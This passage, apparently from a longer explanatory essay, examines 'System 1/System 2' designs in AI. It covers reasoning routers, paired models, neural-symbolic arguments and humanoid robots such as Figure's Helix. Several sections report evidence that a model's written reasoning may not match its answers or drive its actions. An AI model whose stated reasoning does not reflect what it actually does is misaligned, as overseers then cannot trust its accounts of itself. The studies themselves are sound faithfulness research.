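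Thinking too little, the rarer error, may still lower the score more. Suppose again that a correct answer earns 10 points and thinking subtracts 1, and that more thought would have corrected every answer in the 4.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, unnecessary thought on 82 loses 82 points, while too little thought on 45 loses 45 × 9 = 405.

The router reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for always answering quickly and 78.9% for always reasoning, and it used a third fewer tokens than always reasoning. However, its slow mode followed a structured analysis, while the comparison used ordinary written reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the structured analysis rather than from better decisions about when to reason. Of the router's four features, removing uncertainty lowered accuracy the most, but a router that used only the model's confidence reached 75.1%. Uncertainty therefore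 seems useful for predicting when thinking will help, but not sufficient by itself.

This is one small study by independent researchers, so the exact rates may not hold for other models. Du and colleagues also point out that any router that decides in advance can't detect when a question will turn out to be difficult only once work on it has begun.

### One model or a communicating pair

Two models can also work on the same answer, rather than having a router choose between them. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether such a pair does better than one model. A base model serves as "System 1" and predicts the text. A second model, the coprocessor, serves as "System 2". It reads the base model's internal activity and returns a set of vectors, called *latents*, which the base model takes as extra input.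 The two models can therefore exchange information without writing it as text.

For comparison, the researchers gave a single model the same number of extra vectors, learned during training, but it had only about half as many trainable weights as the pair. They ran this comparison with two small models, GPT-2 and a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the best version of the pair, in which both models trained together.

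| Test | GPT-2, single | GPT-2, pair | Qwen-3, single | Qwen-3, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.5 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 38.6 |
| Logic questions (ProsQA) | 97.7 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Average of five general tests | 48.1 | 48.5 | 40.7 | 49.4 |

The single model came close to the pair in most cases. The largest exception is Qwen-3 on the general tests, where the pair led by 8.7 points. That gap is hard to interpret because further training on web text had made Qwen-3 worse at these tests, and the pair's lead may only reflect a smaller drop. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report that a single model did better than the pair when it had as many weights as the pair combined.

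The latents did not specialise either. After general training, the directions in which one latent varied captured, on average, about 99% of the variation in another. The researchers then added a penalty for this overlap and trained the pair on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With 16 latents, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 62.6%. But the penalty did not help with school mathematics, and it made the pair worse at predicting ordinary text. Specialisation can therefore be useful, but building two modules does not guarantee it.

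We can learn little about arbitration from this experiment, because the coprocessor ran on every problem, easy or hard. A second model might still be worthwhile if the system called it only when needed. But the results suggest that much of the benefit of a "System 2" module could come from extra computation, which a single model can often use just as well.

### Are neural networks System 1 and symbolic programs System 2?

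SOFAI usually pairs learned fast solvers with symbolic slow ones, which work by explicit rules. Some researchers think this pairing reflects a general truth about AI. Riedmiller's (2025) Amsterdam master's thesis, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues for this view in detail. It defines the two systems by how they process information and treats speed as a by-product. A neural network learns patterns from examples and applies them without stating a rule. Asked for 385 + 493, it might answer 892, close to the correct 878. A symbolic program applies an explicit rule for addition, so it gets every sum right and anyone can inspect its steps.

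Riedmiller then argues that an intelligent system needs both. A network that answers in one pass can't take more steps when a problem is harder, and exact methods often take far too long. Riedmiller gives the example of collecting 100 kinds of candy bar by visiting as few shops as possible. An exact method may need 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰). A greedy method, which always goes next to the shop that sells the most kinds still missing, needs about 10,000 steps but may visit up to 5.6 times as many shops as necessary. A system with limited time therefore has to approximate. Riedmiller cites AlphaGo as a good combination because it uses its network to guide an enormous search toward the parts worth exploring.

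Sun, in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, draws a similar mapping from psychology. In Sun's theory, people hold much of the same knowledge in both implicit and explicit forms, which work better together than either does alone. Clarion, a computer model of the mind based on this theory, uses neural networks for the implicit form and symbols for the explicit one. Sun's main argument is that the structure of the human mind gives engineers a principled reason to choose one of the many ways to combine networks and symbols. But Sun rejects the simple contrast between fast intuition and slow reasoning, since intuition can be slow and explicit thought may be active from the start.

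The candy-bar argument supports the mapping less than it seems to. It shows that a limited system needs approximations, but the greedy method that provides one is itself an explicit, symbolic program. Riedmiller answers that such methods are hard to find and that learned patterns are quicker and more flexible. That is a good reason to use neural networks, but Riedmiller thereby concedes that a symbolic program can be fast and approximate.

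The mapping also fails to match how systems choose. The Sokoban network DRC plans without any symbolic component, while Russell and Norvig's simple reflex agent consists entirely of explicit rules and predicts nothing. Within a single system, the "System 2" label can even go to the part that involves less looking ahead. One of the two "System 2" solvers that Yan and colleagues use only adjusts the current movement to avoid obstacles, without working out a whole path, whereas the system simulates and checks the "System 1" network's entire path before accepting it.

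Language models raise a more basic difficulty because one network can work in both modes. With the same weights, Claude may answer one request immediately and reason at length about the next, so being a neural network doesn't determine which kind of control it uses. Riedmiller accepts that written reasoning lets language models, in theory, carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, but doubts that they do so in practice. Riedmiller cites written reasoning that doesn't match the answer and the collapse in performance that Shojaee and colleagues found on long puzzles.

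Those doubts are fair for some answers, since models sometimes write reasoning they didn't need, but not for all. In the question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have changed its answer because of the reasoning it had written. Researchers have to test case by case whether a network deliberates, as they do with people.

The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues that Type 2 processing consists of simpler processes chained together through working memory. The two types would then share the same parts but connect them differently. This is a better way to think about language models that reason in text, since the text serves as their working memory.

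Problems are also hard to divide between networks and symbolic programs. De Neys's objection to reserving certain answers for deliberation applies here too. GPT-6 Astra solved most competition mathematics problems in its tests without written reasoning, although such problems would once have seemed to require a slow, explicit method.

Symbolic programs have the clear advantage of following their rules exactly. Riedmiller describes a system built by Li and colleagues in 2024 for visual puzzles that show a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another. A language model writes programs that might express the rule, and an interpreter runs them on the examples. If no program fits within a set limit, the language model guesses the answer directly. The two methods tended to solve different puzzles, with programs better at counting and guesses better at completing patterns. The system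 benefits from having both methods, but a neural network does the important part of each, because the interpreter can only test rules that the language model has written.

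## Robots built with a "System 1" and a "System 2"

SOFAI and ChatGPT's router use their slow part only for some problems. Several robot makers instead run both parts all the time, at different speeds, and call the fast one "System 1" and the slow one "System 2". The slow part sends a signal to the fast part, which always produces the movements. The slow part could update its signal slowly without deliberating, so we need to know how it produces the signal.

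### One command through Helix

In 2025, the Californian company Figure introduced Helix, a model that controls the upper body of its humanoid robots. Helix's System 2 is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, and it has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. Helix's System 1 is a policy with 80 million parameters that runs 200 times a second.

In one of Figure's examples, the robot is given the command "Pick up the desert item" and has a toy cactus within reach. System 2 converts the command, a camera image, and the positions of the wrists and fingers into a single vector (a list of numbers), which it stores in memory shared with System 1. Every 5 milliseconds, System 1 reads the latest vector together with fresh images and joint positions, and outputs new targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. The robot reaches out with the nearer hand and grasps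 the cactus.

If System 2 runs at 8 Hz and System 1 at 200 Hz, System 1 produces 25 sets of targets for each vector. When someone nudges the cactus just after the vector updates, System 1 can correct the hand using its next image, although the vector is still based on the old scene. But System 1 never receives the words of the command, so the vector has to encode the link between "desert item" and the cactus.

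Figure trained both parts together on about 500 hours of recordings of robots that people controlled remotely. It used another vision-language model to generate an instruction that could have led to the movements in each clip. Helix then learned to reproduce the operator's movements from the instruction and the images. Training also adjusted System 2 through the vector, so System 2 learned to produce vectors that made System 1's movements more accurate. Figure gave System 2 slightly older images during training to match the delay on a real robot.

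Neither part of Helix was trained with reward. Helix learned to do what the operator had done in similar situations, which is closer to habit as Miller describes it than to learning from the value of outcomes.

### A third system for balance

In 2026 Figure extended the design to the whole body. *Introducing Helix 02* adds a "System 0", a 10-million-parameter network that runs at 1,000 Hz and handles balance and contact. It takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, and sends commands to the motors. It learned in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

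System 1 now sets targets for every joint, and System 0 has five steps to track each set of targets. For longer commands, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", System 2 produces a sequence of vectors. In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. The announcement includes no success rate or number of attempts.

Of the three parts, System 0 comes closest to reflexive control, since it responds to the state of the body and Figure doesn't describe a step for predicting outcomes. But neither Kahneman nor Evans and Stanovich include a System 0. Figure numbers its parts by speed.

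### Does the slow part compare alternatives?

As the two announcements describe it, System 2 works out which object a command refers to and what to do with it, then passes this to System 1 as context. Figure writes that System 2 "reasons slowly about goals", but neither announcement describes a step in which it predicts the results of several actions and picks one.

System 2 might still be planning, because it could have learned to look ahead internally, as DRC and Leela's policy network did. The sequence of vectors for the dishwasher could be a plan or a learned order in which each stage cues the next. Figure reports no probes or interventions that would distinguish the two.

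One could test this by placing the dishwasher so that its open door blocks the only way to the cupboard. A robot that predicts consequences should close the door before it picks up the bowls, while a robot that follows a learned order would pick up the bowls first and deal with the door when it got there. The layout would have to be new to the robot, because an operator might have shown it the right order for a familiar layout.

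Success rates can't show whether a robot compares alternatives before acting. In September 2026 Figure reported results for a newer version, Helix 2.5. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) explains that Helix 02 had started from an existing vision-language model, whereas Helix 2.5 learned from random initial weights on Figure's own dataset of human behaviour. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version without that training, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A robot could improve at these tasks by recognising more situations, without comparing any more alternatives.

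### What the slow signal contains

*OPENHELIX* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a different robot of the same general design. The system connects a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller policy that controls a simulated arm. The score is the average number of tasks the arm completes in a row, out of five.

They varied how many steps the fast policy took for each update of the slow signal, from 1 to 60. Performance hardly changed, even when the objects were moving. At the 60-step setting, the slow model ran only once, since the policy takes at most 60 steps.

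To find out why, Cui and colleagues looked for the words whose representations were closest to the slow signal while a blue block slid to the left. These mostly named the target object, the action and the spatial relations in the instruction. The signal was always closer to "right" than to "left", whichever way the arm moved. It mostly repeated information from the instruction and barely reflected changes in the scene.

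The slow model was still useful. In a test with 100 sequences of tasks, removing its vision cut the score from 3.45 to 1.77. The researchers then added a training task in which the slow signal alone had to predict the arm's movements, so that the model had to use the image. This raised the score to 4.01. In the full test of 1,000 sequences, the gain from this training was smaller:

| Version | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
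|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the slow model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With the slow model and the added training task, updated every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| The same, updated every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The slow model therefore helped mainly with unfamiliar wording. The drop to 1.77 is harder to interpret, because the fast policy did much better alone. Without vision, the slow model may have sent a signal that misled the fast policy, in which case the drop exaggerates how much vision contributes.

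Even the improved signal worked about equally well at 10 and 60 steps. If the slow part had been revising a plan as the scene changed, it should have done worse when it observed the scene only once, but a single observation at the start was nearly enough. This result applies to short tasks in simulation, and Helix may use its slow signal differently.

### When a slow update is worth its cost

FiS-VLA combines the two parts more closely. In *Fast-in-Slow*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built its fast part from the last two blocks of layers in the slow model, so it keeps some of what the slow model learned from images and text. The fast part also receives fresh images, the robot's position and a 3D scan of the scene. They tested ratios of slow updates to fast actions from 1:1 to 1:8, and the robot succeeded most often at 1:4.

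Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, asked when such an update is worth making. Zhang's answer resembles the cost-benefit theories of human arbitration, but the robot applies it at every step. The *value of intervention* in situation s is

VoI(s) = P(collapse | s) × E[Δ | collapse, s]

A collapse means that the fast part would do worse alone than with a correction from the slow part, by more than a set margin. The first term is the probability of a collapse, and the second is the average improvement, Δ, that the correction would bring if a collapse occurred. The robot should run the slow part when VoI(s) is greater than the cost of running it.

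Suppose an update subtracts 1 point from the robot's score but adds 30 if a collapse occurs. While the arm moves through empty space, the chance of a collapse is 2%, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. That is less than the 1 point lost, so the robot should skip the update. As the gripper closes on an awkward handle, the chance rises to 10% and the expected gain to 3 points, so the robot should update.

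If a collapse is equally likely at every step and lasts until the next update, the robot gains nothing by choosing its moments. It should update every k steps, where k minimises

cost per step = c/k + wπk/2

Here c is the penalty for an update, π is the chance of a collapse at each step, and w is the penalty for each step spent in that state. As updates become rarer, the first term falls and the second rises, because a collapse lasts longer. The best interval is √(2c/(wπ)), which is √16 = 4 steps when c = 1, w = 12.5 and π = 0.01. In Zhang's simulations, choosing when to update raised success by only half a percentage point when difficulty was uniform, but by about 6 points when it was concentrated in certain steps.

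The times for slow and fast steps vary widely between systems. On one graphics card, a slow update of FiS-VLA took 52 milliseconds and a fast action took 55. The "fast" part needs that long because it refines each action in four rounds and processes fresh visual input in each. The robot system RoboICL sends its slow queries to a language model over the internet and waits 36 to 52 seconds for each answer, while its fast steps take 40 milliseconds. The ratio of slow to fast time is therefore about a thousand times larger in RoboICL than in FiS-VLA, although both have a "System 2".

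Zhang also tested whether FiS-VLA benefits from a newer slow signal. After further training on four simulated tasks, the model predicted actions for recorded demonstrations that it had not seen. Zhang gave the fast part either a new slow signal or one that was one, two, four or eight steps old, and measured how far its predictions were from the recorded actions. None of the older signals increased the average error. Updating every eight steps instead of every step cut the average time per action from 108 to 51 milliseconds.

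The fast part did respond to the signal, since a signal from a different task raised the error by 0.275, or 11%. Signals that were eight steps old *lowered* the error by 0.25, almost as large a change, which contradicts Zhang's claim that the effect of a signal from a different task is ten times larger than any effect of age. There is no obvious reason why old information should help that much, so the measurements may be too noisy to show more than that fresh signals had no clear benefit.

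Zhang also attempted a more important closed-loop test, in which the robot carries out its own actions and responds to what happens. Neither of the two differently trained versions completed a task. Every run ended within 23 steps because the model output a position the arm could not reach. With no successful runs, the test could not show whether fresher signals would help the robot succeed. Zhang attributes the failures to limited training, since a full version would have needed more memory than four consumer graphics cards provide.

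The recorded demonstrations also contain few surprises, when a new look at the scene should be most valuable. Zhang's results therefore don't refute Chen and colleagues' finding that a 1:4 ratio works best, which came from robots that could do the tasks. Success also fell from 69% to 62% when Chen and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserves the slow model's ability to predict text or actions, so what the slow model has learned can matter even if its latest output doesn't.

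### Robots that write out their reasoning

Other robots have a slow part that produces sentences. Researchers can read and alter these sentences, but the sentences may not control the robot's movements. Zhang tested a slow model of this kind with a fast policy in closed loop and got better results. A vision-language model generated the next subgoal from the scene, and this replaced the fast policy's current instruction. In other versions, the slow model selected one of three possible actions. A robot counted as stalled when its hand had hardly moved for 15 steps.

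| What the slow model did | First set of tasks | Second set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 of 90 | 48 of 100 |
| Rewrote the instruction every 25 steps | 39 of 90 | 6 of 100 |
| Rewrote it when the robot stalled | 43 of 90 | Not tested |
| Rewrote it at a stall, then restored the original at the next one | 54 of 90 | 48 of 100 |
| Chose one of three actions when the robot stalled | 56 of 90 | Not tested |
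| The same, with the three actions in random order | 57 of 90 | Not tested |

The differences in the first set could be due to chance, given how many versions Zhang compared, but the drop to 6 successes in the second set could not. The slow model's subgoals sounded plausible but often led the fast policy away from a task it could already do. The robot did better when it soon returned to its original instruction.

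Training one model to produce both the reasoning and the actions doesn't guarantee that the two are connected either. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that written reasoning is harmful or useless unless two conditions are met, one being that the text influences the actions. Imitating examples of reasoning followed by action isn't enough, because the model can learn to produce each separately.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) has since tested DeepThinkVLA by corrupting its reasoning before it acts. The robot's actions depended on which objects the text mentioned, but not on the order of the steps, the spatial terms or whether the text was coherent. If shuffling the steps of a plan makes no difference, the robot isn't following it as a plan. The text seems to point the policy to the right object, much like the signal in OpenHelix.

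There are at least two ways to strengthen the connection between a robot's reasoning and its actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions, and reduces it by picking the candidate action that best fits the plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training, rewarding a model for reasoning that matches what it observes and whose steps follow from one another. On an artificial set of unusual situations, the retrained model responded to the relevant change 1.6 times as well as a leading model. That is encouraging, but a score for coherent text is only indirect evidence that the text determines the action. Corrupting the retrained model's reasoning and checking whether its actions change would test this directly.

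### Robots that compare actions before moving

Some robots do have an explicit step for comparing alternatives. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a policy proposes several action sequences, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. This is decision-time planning, whether or not it is labeled System 2.

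*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gives good evidence that the predictions can affect the choice of action. Five versions of a policy proposed actions for real robots, a world model generated a video of each proposal's predicted outcome, and a separate network scored the videos. Replacing the world model with one that predicted the effects of actions more accurately raised the success rate on a two-armed robot by 8.4 percentage points on average. The proposals and the scoring network stayed the same, so the improvement should have come from better predictions.

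The benefits are often smaller. In *Motus2* (2026), choosing among candidates raised a robot's success rate from 65.0% to 67.5%, which is one extra success in 40 attempts (20 at each of two tasks). Using the world model to train the policy instead raised the rate to 72.5%, and doing both raised it to 75.0%. Training produced the larger gain, as in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues studied.

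Zhang's robot had a step for comparing possible actions, but its choices did not depend on which outcome was better. The slow model received the predicted results of three actions and was supposed to choose the best. In 524 of 573 cases, it chose the third. When Zhang shuffled the order, its choices were spread almost evenly over the three actions, and the robot succeeded just as often. The slow model seems to have chosen by position in the list, and choosing at random would have worked as well.

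*Back on Track* (2026) combines comparison with arbitration. An ordinary policy controls the robot until a monitor detects that the robot has gone off track. A planner then simulates many action sequences in a world model, carries out the first few steps of the best one, and returns control to the policy. If the policy still hasn't recovered, the monitor calls the planner again. The planner has to run while the robot is moving, so its world model predicts a compact description of the scene instead of video. The planner also searches only close to the actions the policy proposes, because the world model's predictions become unreliable for unusual actions.

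In this design, as in TD-MPC2, the part that compares alternatives has to be quick. How often a component runs doesn't determine whether it deliberates. Helix's System 2 would be no more deliberative if it ran once a second instead of eight times, and a planner that ran 200 times a second would still compare alternatives.

### The engineering case for two speeds

According to Cui and colleagues, a system called LCB introduced the two-part structure, and a later one, DP-VLA, was the first to justify it by dual-process theory. The practical reason for the split is that large models contain more knowledge but take longer to run. An early robot model with 55 billion parameters produced only 1 to 3 actions a second, while small policies reach about 50.

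Suppose a cup is sliding across a table at half a metre per second. It moves about 6 centimetres between updates at 8 Hz, enough for a hand to miss it, but only 2.5 millimetres between updates at 200 Hz. The instruction to pick up the cup stays the same. It therefore makes sense to process the instruction with a large model that runs occasionally, and the cup's position with a small one that runs constantly.

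Cui and colleagues tested a single large model that chooses its actions from the previous six images. It always succeeded with stationary objects and never with moving ones. A small policy succeeded 82% of the time with stationary objects and between 46% and 84% of the time with moving ones, depending on their path. They caution that they tested only one large model, and that its use of old images may explain its failure better than its size.

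Splitting the robot by speed also lets engineers put the two parts on separate processors and improve each one independently, as Figure does. Because OpenHelix and FiS-VLA worked about as well with old signals in these tests, their engineers can run the large model less often and save computation. The finding casts doubt only on the claim that the large model is thinking about what the robot should do next.
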